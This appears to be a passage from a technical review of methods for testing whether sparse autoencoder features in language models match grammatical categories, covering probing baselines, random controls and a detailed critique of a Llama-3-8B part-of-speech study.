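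In the same study, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. A treebank comparison would have the same flaw if it took a feature's maximum over all the pieces of a word and gave the dense probe only one piece.

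A dense probe can also outscore sparse autoencoder features partly because it reproduces annotation errors. In CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single feature, a 128-feature probe and logistic regression on the raw activations. All three were about equally accurate overall when scored against the votes. On the examples where the vote and the label disagreed, the single feature matched the vote most often and logistic regression least often.

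This result is partly a matter of arithmetic. There are only two possible answers, so a classifier that disagrees with the label on these examples must agree with the vote, and random guessing would match the vote 50% of the time. But the result also fits a real difference between the methods. A dense probe trained on automatically assigned tags can learn the tagger's systematic mistakes, while a single feature has little to adjust besides a threshold.

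### Decomposition as the aim

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an SAE is meant to decompose information, not to beat a probe. A dense probe for NOUN is a single list of weights, so it cannot show whether the model has one noun category or separate ones for singular and plural. Someone also has to choose its label before training. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

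In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to decompose dense probes. They trained the probes on UD treebanks in 23 languages for properties such as number, gender and tense, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Each probe covers one property in one language and takes as input the sum of a sentence's activation vectors.

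They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributes to a probe's output. If w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ the feature's dictionary entry, changing the feature's activation from fᵢ to fᵢ′ on one token changes the probe's score by

(fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(w · dᵢ)

For example, if w · dᵢ is 2 and the activation drops from 1.5 to 0, the score falls by 3. A sentence's score would then fall from 2 to −1, and the probe's probability for plural would fall from 88% to 27%. Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 features with the largest effects for each probe.

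Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages lowered the Llama-3-8B probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

The drop in performance is partly expected, because the researchers selected the features for their effect on the probes. It is also evidence about the probes rather than the language model. If a probe relies on something that merely accompanies plurals, its most influential features will reflect that too. The researchers therefore also altered the features during machine translation to change the grammar of the output, which is more direct evidence about the model. The sums over whole sentences do not give precision or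 recall for single words, but a researcher could train a dense probe on individual words and use the same formula to rank features for a k-sparse probe.

The reply also implies that if SAE training finds meaningful parts, a few trained features should predict a label much better than a few features from a dictionary that could not learn freely.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary entries stay random and the encoder learns. In the soft-frozen version, each entry can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when a feature fires stay random, and only the thresholds and the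 decoder learn.

They scored the SAEs on five groups of tasks from SAEBench, such as profession, sentiment and programming language. The table shows probe accuracy for one SAE design with 160 active features per token. Guessing would give 0.50.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, k = 1 | Gemma-2-2B, k = 5 | Llama-3-8B, k = 1 | Llama-3-8B, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.766 | 0.874 |
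| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.689 | 0.771 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.848 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.798 |

In the main comparison, which uses one feature, the best frozen version scored 0.69 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. With five features, the best frozen version scored 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained SAE, depending on the model, layer and SAE design. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good probing scores, whether for single features or small groups, do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

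The gaps look larger when expressed as error rates. On Gemma-2-2B with five features, the trained SAE gets 15.1% of the examples wrong and the frozen-decoder version 20.3%, about a third more.

The frozen encoder is also the most relevant of the three versions to treebank scores, which depend only on when features fire. The encoder determines this, and it is still trained without restriction when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. With five features on Gemma-2-2B, the frozen encoder makes 78% more errors than the trained SAE. However, one feature with a random direction achieves 62% of the trained feature's gain over guessing. The prediction therefore holds, but by a smaller margin than one would expect if most of the SAE's performance came from training.

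The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, because its entries can still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature of the model. But an entry can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that point. Nearly all directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so an entry can turn a long way toward almost any feature.

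None of these tasks involves treebank labels, so the gap for NOUN or nsubj could be wider or narrower. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as the SAE under test, with several random seeds. Training each SAE took them about 12 hours on one GPU. A researcher who only needs to know when features fire could build a rough substitute for the frozen encoder without training, by drawing random directions and setting each threshold so that the feature fires about as often as the real SAE's features do.

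### SAEs on untrained language models

A frozen SAE still receives activations from a trained language model, which may already arrange words by grammar. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed the language model's training instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

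A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. This evaluation did not score grammatical labels. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the judgements were about as accurate for the random transformers as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a further control that replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it occurred.

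Random weights therefore preserve something that the noise destroys, probably the identity of the word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, because their features responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores fail to show that SAEs on trained models find anything more, not that these SAEs find nothing more.

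This suggests that even features from an untrained transformer would score well on some treebank tags, because a feature for "the" matches DET well whether or not the model has learned any grammar.

### Lexical baselines and control tasks

The lexical baseline is the comparison that requires the least computation. It gives each word its usual label from the training data. In the version that Pimentel and colleagues describe, words that do not occur in the training data get the most common label overall.

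The rule for unknown words can affect how SAE features compare with a lookup baseline. Suppose a test sample of 10,000 tokens contains 1,600 nouns, and 300 of the tokens are unknown words, 150 of them nouns. A lookup over all 17 tags labels every unknown word a noun, since NOUN is the most common tag, and finds all 150. A lookup for the yes-or-no question "is this a noun?" labels every unknown word "no" and misses all 150. This lowers the baseline's recall by about 9 percentage points and makes the SAE features look better in comparison.

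Lexical baselines leave more room for improvement on relations than on tags. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, they left 30% of the uncertainty about relations unexplained, compared with 18% for tags.

A control task tests whether the probe could have memorised the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word form the same random tag wherever it occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method and gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without learning anything about its role in the sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

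Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tags. Probes on ELMo's second contextual layer were about as accurate on tags as probes on a random representation, but much more selective. Selectivity can also be negative. In Voita and Titov's experiment, a multi-layer probe on ELMo's context-free layer scored 2.6 points higher on the random tags than on the real ones.

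Control tasks have drawn two objections. Pimentel and colleagues argue that giving each word form a random label creates a task unlike natural language, since no word is ever ambiguous, and that a lookup table easily solves it for every known word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on how easily a probe can tell words apart in the representation.

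With SAE features, control accuracy depends on both k and the dictionary. A probe with access to all 131,072 features has enough capacity to memorise words, so its score should be compared with a control. A probe with five weights cannot memorise thousands of words from any dictionary, so high selectivity at k = 5 is almost guaranteed.

Frequent words are an exception. For yes-or-no labels, *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) assigns the control label to each word form with a probability equal to the real label's base rate. If "the" accounts for 600 of 10,000 tokens, a control label modelled on NOUN includes it in about 16% of draws. If the control label covers 1,600 tokens in one of those draws, a feature for "the" has an F1 of 0.55. The control score therefore needs averaging over many draws.

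Here are invented F1 scores for two labels. The second is "subject", scored only on nouns.

| | DET | Subject, among nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Five features, trained SAE | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Five features, frozen encoder | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Five features, random transformer | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Lexical baseline | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The score of 0.95 for determiners is not evidence that the features encode grammar beyond word identity, because a word list scores slightly higher. The features might still represent determiners as a category, but showing this would require a test on held-out or ambiguous words. The score of 0.75 for subjects is better evidence because it is far above every baseline and two thirds of the way from the lexical baseline to the dense probe. Reports should therefore give baselines with label scores, since the gap between them matters more than the score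 itself.

### Inserting a feature's favourite words

A feature that beats the lexical baseline on average may still depend on a few particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, found the tokens that activated each one most strongly, and inserted a few of these tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

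They suggest that SAEs may favour such cues because the sparsity penalty removes small activations. For example, a reasoning passage might contribute an activation of 1 along the direction for the word "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that vary with the wording. Both parts have the same total squared length, but a penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every activation reduces the first to 0.8 and the others to zero. This explanation assumes that the model has no single direction for reasoning itself. Grammatical categories may be less affected, because if the model has a single direction for nouns, an SAE can keep it as easily as the direction for a word.

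The insertion test needs adapting for treebank labels, because a determiner feature should fire when someone inserts "the". It is better to insert a word that can have several tags. If a feature seems to represent subordinating conjunctions and fires most strongly on "that", the researcher can insert "that book", where "that" is a determiner. The feature should fire only if it represents the word rather than the category. If the model reads from left to right, the researcher has to score the feature at "book" or later, because the model hasn't seen "book" when it processes "that".

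### Positive controls

Baselines help researchers detect scores that are too high. Positive controls, where the right answer is known in advance, show whether the method can find a category that is present.

In the most artificial test, which used no language, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on vectors of 100 numbers, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four still captured 71% of the variance. If real SAEs behave similarly, we can infer little about the language model from the absence of a feature for a rare relation.

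Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages, including a simplified English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. More than 99% of the sentences the model generated were grammatical. The best SAE features had these correlations with the parts of speech:

| Part of speech | Correlation |
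|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.999 |
| Adjectives | 0.985 |
| Verbs | 0.964 |
| Conjunctions | 0.932 |

If the ten words of a category are equally common and the category covers a sixth of the text, a feature for just one of them would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with the category. These features therefore group different words together. But every word in this language has one part of speech, so a lookup table could label every word correctly without context, and the experiment cannot show that SAE features use context.

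Menon and colleagues also show how easily a search for features can fail. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how many generated sentences were still grammatical. For TopK SAEs, the share ranged from 92% to 0.4% depending on how they normalised the data. For SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations, it never exceeded about 1%. The penalised SAEs consistently lacked interpretable features, although the transformer had clearly learned the grammar. Altering even the good adjective feature had no visible effect on the output until they added a term to the SAE's training that rewards such effects.

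In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy provide a control in which context matters. Their sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with five verbs and 77 occupations that can be subject or object, making 159 combinations of word and position. They compared ordinary TopK SAEs with supervised ones, whose training assigns one feature to each combination. The score is each feature's AUC for its combination, averaged over features.

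| Model | TopK SAE | Supervised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% |

The two columns are not quite comparable. The supervised average covers 159 features, each with its own combination. The TopK average covers every feature in a dictionary of 1,024 or more, each scored on whichever combination suits it best, so surplus features can lower the TopK average.

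A feature can score highly by detecting a word regardless of its grammatical role. With 77 occupations, a feature that fires equally on "actor" in either position scores 99.4% for "actor as subject". Every TopK average and one of the supervised averages are below 99.4%.

The dense probes in the same study give clearer evidence that the model's activations contain a noun's position in linear form. On Qwen3-8B, a linear probe choosing from all 77 occupations identified the subject correctly in 99.9% of sentences. A probe that detected the two nouns in a sentence but not their order would get only about half right. Scoring each feature only on sentences that contain its noun would show whether the TopK SAEs have separated out the position information.

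## Part-of-speech tags in Llama-3-8B under several measures

Bondielli and colleagues compared one SAE for Llama-3-8B with all 17 UD tags and scored the agreement in several ways. A classifier that weighs 498 chosen features tags 87% of words correctly. With the same 498 features, if a match is counted whenever any one of a tag's features fires, only about 19% of the matches are correct on simple test sentences.

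### From 131,072 features to 498

The activations come from layer 30, close to the model's output, and each word gets those of its leftmost piece. The procedure has five steps, of which the first four use GUM's training split:

1. For each tag, train an L1-penalised logistic classifier to separate words with that tag from all other words, using every feature that fired in the treebank and giving rare tags extra weight.
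2. Rank the features with positive weights, largest first.
3. Go down the ranking until at least one of the features fires on 95% of the tag's words. These features are the tag's group.
4. Pool the 17 groups and train a new classifier that chooses among all 17 tags using only the pooled features.
5. On the test split, count how often each group fires on words of each tag.

The groups range from 4 features for coordinating conjunctions to 82 for X, the tag for leftover words. About 12% of the pooled features belong to more than one group. This table compares the pooled features with the full SAE and with several baselines:

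| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The 498 pooled features | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Full activation vector, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embedding, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features, with a random tag for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 498 random SAE features | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Dropping more than 99% of the features lowers accuracy by one point and macro F1 by two. With a lower coverage target that keeps about a third as many features, the drop is roughly five points. The result is also stable across the model, since the same procedure selects 530 features at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15.

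Bondielli and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.81 for the 498 features, with separate scores for each tag. These scores cover 177,410 words, or 70% of the treebank, which is too many for a test split. They probably include words the classifier was trained on, so the cross-validated figures in the table are safer to use.

### Four contrasting tags

The tags differ far more than the averages suggest.

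| | DET | NOUN | INTJ | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the training split | 14,307 | 29,289 | 1,860 | 331 |
| Features with a nonzero weight in step 1 | 2,647 | 10,043 | 1,010 | 916 |
| Features in the tag's group | 11 | 34 | 38 | 82 |
| Group's recall on the test split | 0.977 | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.727 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.093 | 0.122 |
| Precision of the 498-feature classifier | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
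| Recall of the 498-feature classifier | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 of the 498-feature classifier | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Determiners and nouns score well on every measure here, although the noun classifier in step 1 needs 10,043 features and the noun group only 34. The group is small because coverage requires just one firing per word, while the classifier must also reject everything that is not a noun.

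The X tag has the largest group of features and the lowest recall. In GUM it is used mostly for foreign words, and Universal Dependencies gives "alcalde" and "Ciao" as examples. The group has 82 features for 331 training words, or about one for every four words. It covered at least 95% of the X words in training but only 73% in the test split, which suggests that many of its features are specific to particular words or languages. Recall for symbols, which have 281 training words, was also well below 95%, at 88.9%. The other 15 tags have a recall between 92.4% and 99.4%.

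The classifier finds nearly nine in ten interjections and X words, but it also wrongly assigns these tags to many other words. It tagged about 2,100 words as X, of which about 290 were correct (recall 0.88, precision 0.14). A classifier behaves this way when rare tags get extra weight in training. This weighting matters for the macro average, because interjections, symbols and X make up only 1.4% of the words but lower macro F1 from 0.89 to 0.81.

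### Why coverage flatters a group

Because coverage ignores false alarms, a group containing one feature that always fires would have a coverage of 100% for all 17 tags.

Large groups can reach high coverage even without such a feature. Suppose that 60 features have nothing to do with grammar, and each fires independently on 5% of tokens. The chance that none of them fires on a given word is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the group covers about 95% of the words of any tag. Proper nouns have a group of exactly 60 features. Smaller groups need features that fire more often:

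| Number of unrelated features | Tag with a group of this size | Share of tokens on which each must fire for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | CCONJ | 53% |
| 11 | DET | 24% |
| 34 | NOUN | 8% |
| 60 | PROPN | 5% |
| 82 | X | 4% |

A typical SAE feature fires much less often than this. At the earlier example's rate of one token in 680, 60 features would cover about 8% of words. Dictionaries also contain dense features, some of which fire on as many as half of all tokens. Five independent features that each fire on half of all tokens would cover 97% of the words with any given tag. Sun and colleagues found more dense features in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and if layer 30 of Llama-3-8B is similar, a few of them could supply most of a group's coverage.

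Every feature that Bondielli and colleagues put in a tag's group has a large positive weight in that tag's classifier, so most of these features probably fire more often on the tag's words than elsewhere. Coverage doesn't measure how much more often.

It also makes a group look compact when one of its features is unspecific. Suppose the first ten features for adjectives each fire on a different 5% of adjectives and on nothing else, for a coverage of 50%. If the next feature fires on 90% of all tokens, including 90% of the remaining adjectives, it raises the coverage to 95%. The search stops as early as 11 features only because the last one fires on nearly every token.

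High recall on the test split rules out groups that merely fit the training words, as the group for X partly did. It does not rule out high recall by chance, because 60 unrelated features that each fire on 5% of tokens would together cover 95% of the test words too.

### False alarms on simple sentences

The clearest measurement of false alarms uses short sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". Some versions add an adjective or adverb, and some also add punctuation. The test counts a tag as predicted whenever any feature in the tag's group fires on a word, so one word can have several predicted tags.

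Averaged over the sentence types, recall was 0.937, precision 0.192 and F1 0.318. Because every word has exactly one correct tag, dividing recall by precision gives the number of groups that fire on an average word:

0.937 / 0.192 ≈ 4.9

So the right group nearly always fires, along with about four wrong ones.

Features for the first token account for part of this. In sentences like "I walk", where the first token is half the sentence, about 6.0 groups fire per word. When an adverb and punctuation are added, the first token is only a quarter of the sentence, and the figure drops to 5.1. But most other sentence types also have between four and five groups per word, so first-token features are not the main cause.

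The sentences with "have" happen to test whether a group follows a word's form or its function. In "I have a dog", UD tags "have" as VERB because it is the main verb. In their plots for these sentences, however, the researchers attribute two peaks under AUX to "have" and "had", so the test apparently treated both forms as auxiliaries. Recall on the basic version of these sentences was still 0.977. "Have" or "had" makes up at least a quarter of the words, so even if every miss was on one of these forms, the auxiliary group fired on about 90% of their occurrences. If the labels are as they appear, the auxiliary group responds to "have" even where it is not an auxiliary.

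### How many groups fire on a word in ordinary text

For the GUM test split, Bondielli and colleagues summarise the overlap between groups in a score called distinctiveness. Let M(c, c′) be the share of words tagged c on which the group for tag c′ fires. The score for tag c is

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

where the sum runs over all 17 groups. The numerator is the recall of the tag's own group. The denominator is the average number of groups that fire on a word with this tag, so dividing recall by distinctiveness gives that number.

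The mean distinctiveness is 0.27 and the recall is 0.95, so about 3.5 groups fire on a typical word, one of them correct. By the same calculation, 2.8 groups fire on an average determiner or noun, 4.3 on a pronoun, 6.0 on an X word and 9.9 on an interjection. If the tags are as common in the test split as in the training split, the average over all words is 3.3.

If every group that fires counts as a prediction, each word receives 3.3 predictions on average, of which 0.96 are correct. This gives a rough precision of 0.29 and an F1 of about 0.45, somewhat better than on the constructed sentences. The 498-feature classifier does far better with the same features because it can give strong activations more weight than weak ones and count some features as evidence against a tag.

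On average, a tag's group fires on about 18% of the words of each other tag. How much this lowers precision depends on the tag's base rate. For nouns, which make up 16.5% of the words, an 18% false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.5. For subordinating conjunctions, which make up 1.6%, it would give about 0.08, even though the group's recall is 0.976.

The paper compares distinctiveness with a chance level of 1/17, or about 0.06, which is the score when all 17 groups fire equally often on a tag's words. The mean of 0.27 is well above chance, so the groups contain information about the tags. But the paper also interprets a score of 1 to mean that a tag's group fires only on that tag's words, which the formula does not measure.

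In a hypothetical case with three equally common tags, the noun group fires on every word, while the verb group fires on exactly the verbs and the determiner group on exactly the determiners.

| Tag | Groups that fire on a word with this tag | Distinctiveness | Share of the group's firings that are on its own tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| VERB | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DET | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

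The noun group gets a perfect score although two thirds of its firings are wrong. The verb and determiner groups fire only on their own tags' words, but they score 0.5 because the noun group also fires on those words. The formula measures how many other groups fire on a tag's words. To measure whether a group fires only on its own tag's words, the denominator would have to sum over tags for a fixed group. That version would still differ from precision because it would weight rare and common tags equally.

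The two readings lead to different conclusions about interjections. Under the formula, nine groups besides the interjection group fire on a typical interjection. This would make sense for a tag that, as Bondielli and colleagues note, includes forms as varied as "like", "well" and "God". Under the verbal description, the interjection group itself fires on more than half of the words of an average other tag. If 1% of words were interjections, the group's precision would be about 0.02. It is unclear from the published text which measure the program computed.

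The overall overlap is the same in both versions because they sum the same 17-by-17 table in a different order. An average of 3.9 groups fire per word when all tags count equally.

Comparing layers shows that this overlap has little effect on a classifier's accuracy. Mean distinctiveness is 0.15 at layer 2, 0.32 at layer 15 and 0.27 at layer 30. If recall is about 0.95 at every layer, about six groups fire on each word at layer 2, nearly twice as many as at layer 30, but the compact classifier's accuracy is 0.87 at both layers 2 and 30. The noun group has 12 features at layer 2 and 34 at layer 30, so a smaller group isn't necessarily more distinctive.

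Much of the overlap is unsurprising. The groups for subordinating conjunctions and prepositions overlap on words like "after" and "since", which can be either, and the verb and noun groups overlap on words like "drink". The adjective features fire on many nouns, which Bondielli and colleagues connect with the fact that adjectives modify nouns.

Another possible cause is that layer 30 is late in the model, where features may predict the next word. Sun and colleagues found dense features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that promote next tokens beginning with a certain letter. If layer 30 of Llama-3-8B has features that similarly predict a noun, they would fire on determiners and adjectives and count as false alarms for NOUN. Scoring each feature against the next word's tag as well as the current word's would show whether this happens.

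### The role of word identity

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role in these results. Their evidence is the control task with random tags, on which the probe's accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.54 and its macro F1 to 0.42. (The text gives the real probe's macro F1 as 0.97, but this must be a misprint, since the table of results has 0.78 and the stated gap is 34 to 37 points.)

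Predicting a word's real tag is different from the control task and much easier, because words with the same tag tend to have similar vectors and a probe can exploit that without memorising each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a linear probe on ELMo was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% on random ones.

The embedding baseline is a probe at layer 0, where a token has the same vector in every sentence, so the probe cannot use context. The baseline still reaches an accuracy of 0.88, which is also 34 points above the random-tag score. A gap of this size therefore supports the claim that the SAE probe does more than memorise words, but not the claim that word identity matters little.

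In English, the word itself largely determines its tag. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that giving every word its most frequent tag is about 92% accurate on the Wall Street Journal corpus, while people and the best taggers reach about 97%. In that corpus, 55% of tokens are words that can have more than one tag. Even if all the errors fall on these tokens, this method still tags about 85% of them correctly, because one tag is usually much more common than the others.

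These figures are for a different corpus and a tagset with 45 tags, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.88 for GUM. But they show that only a few points of overall accuracy depend on context, so overall accuracy is a weak test of whether features represent grammatical categories.

The SAE features and the embedding tie on both accuracy and macro F1. The SAE features may be useful only because they identify the word, or they may have lost some information about the word and gained an equal amount from context. Each probe mislabels 12 out of 100 words. If both probes mislabel the same 12, the SAE features add nothing to the embedding. If their errors don't overlap, the two inputs together could in principle identify all 100 tags.

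Hewitt and colleagues found evidence of the second pattern in RoBERTa, a bidirectional model. When they subtracted the embedding's score, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. When they conditioned on the embedding instead, they found that only the information already in the embedding had decayed. The same test would work here with the SAE features in place of the layer.

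The dense probe at layer 30 is the best evidence in the study that context helps. Its accuracy is 0.92, and it makes a third fewer errors than the embedding probe. The SAE probe does no better than the embedding probe, so either the SAE loses the extra information or a probe with 130,246 inputs cannot learn to use it from this much text. Bondielli and colleagues value the SAE for its decomposition and do not claim that its features make better probes.

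They also give word identity a large role in their own explanation of the group sizes. They point out that a category with a handful of fixed forms needs only a few features, each for one form, and none of these has to represent the category. They therefore attribute the difference between compact and broad groups mainly to how much the words in each category vary.

GUM's vocabulary is consistent with features that each respond to a single word. According to Universal Dependencies, the corpus has only 22 dictionary forms tagged DET and 15 word forms tagged PART, and the groups for these tags have 11 and 8 features, respectively. Since a few words such as "the" and "a" make up most determiners, a group of about this size could plausibly reach 95% coverage with one feature per word. In the constructed sentences, the same share of the determiner group fired whenever the only determiner was "the",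 and the share varied only when other determiners appeared.

A direct test would use words whose tag changes with context. Pimentel and colleagues show why tagging needs context with the word "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". In both sentences, the words before "blind" give the model a good clue to its tag. If the verb group fires on "blind" in both, it is tracking the word, and if it fires only in the second, it is tracking the part of speech. Scoring only such words in GUM would exclude most of the cases that a lookup table gets right.

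### The comparison with random features

To show that the selected features matter, Bondielli and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the 498 with random features from the SAE. Accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.69 when half are replaced, to 0.49 when three quarters are replaced, and to 0.24 when all are replaced.

The selected features clearly carry more information about tags than random ones, but random features are a weak baseline. With 192 active features per token, 498 random features would fire an average of 0.7 times per word in total. If these firings were spread evenly over the features, about half of all words would activate none of them, and the classifier would have no information about those words. By contrast, step 3 guarantees that nearly every word in the training split activates at least one selected feature.

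A harder baseline would replace each selected feature with a random one that fires about equally often. An even harder baseline would run the whole procedure, including the search with labels, on an SAE with a frozen random encoder. This would show how much of the 0.87 comes from what the SAE learned and how much comes from choosing the best 498 of 131,072 features.

### Scores for single features

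Bondielli and colleagues reject a one-to-one match between tags and features because the probes give positive weights to many features and every tag needs at least four features for 95% coverage. But they report no precision, recall or F1 for any single feature.

Neither observation rules out a good single feature. A classifier will add features as long as each one improves its predictions a little, even if the first does nearly all the work. And a feature with a recall of 90% fails the coverage target by itself. Here are two ways in which 11 features could cover 95% of determiners:

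- One feature fires on 90% of determiners with a precision of 99%, and ten others add the remaining 5 points. The best single F1 is 0.94.
- Each feature fires on one word form, and the most common form, "the", makes up 60% of determiners. The best single F1 is 0.75.

The first case would be close to a one-to-one match, and the second would be a small word list. Both could have the same coverage, group size and recall on the test split.

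The published weights suggest large differences between tags. One feature dominates each of the classifiers for determiners and punctuation, with a weight of about 5.5, and to a lesser degree those for coordinating conjunctions (4.3), pronouns (2.7) and verbs (2.2). For adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs, the largest weight is about 0.8 or less, and no feature stands out. But weights don't measure agreement, because a feature that activates weakly needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

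Probes limited to a few features would be a fairer test. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used such probes to compare SAE designs on seven categories from the Penn Treebank, an older English treebank with its own tagset. Plural nouns are the only open-class category among the seven. The others include determiners, coordinating conjunctions and personal pronouns, and a few word-specific features can cover much of each. Chanin and colleagues took activations from the last piece of each word, which suits a left-to-right model better than the first piece.

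Bondielli and colleagues have published Llama-3-8B's layer-30 activations for GUM together with the tags. Anyone can use them to compute the precision and recall of the dominant determiner feature on the test split, first for all words and then without "the". If recall stays high on the remaining determiners, the claim that no single feature matches a tag is wrong for at least the determiner tag.
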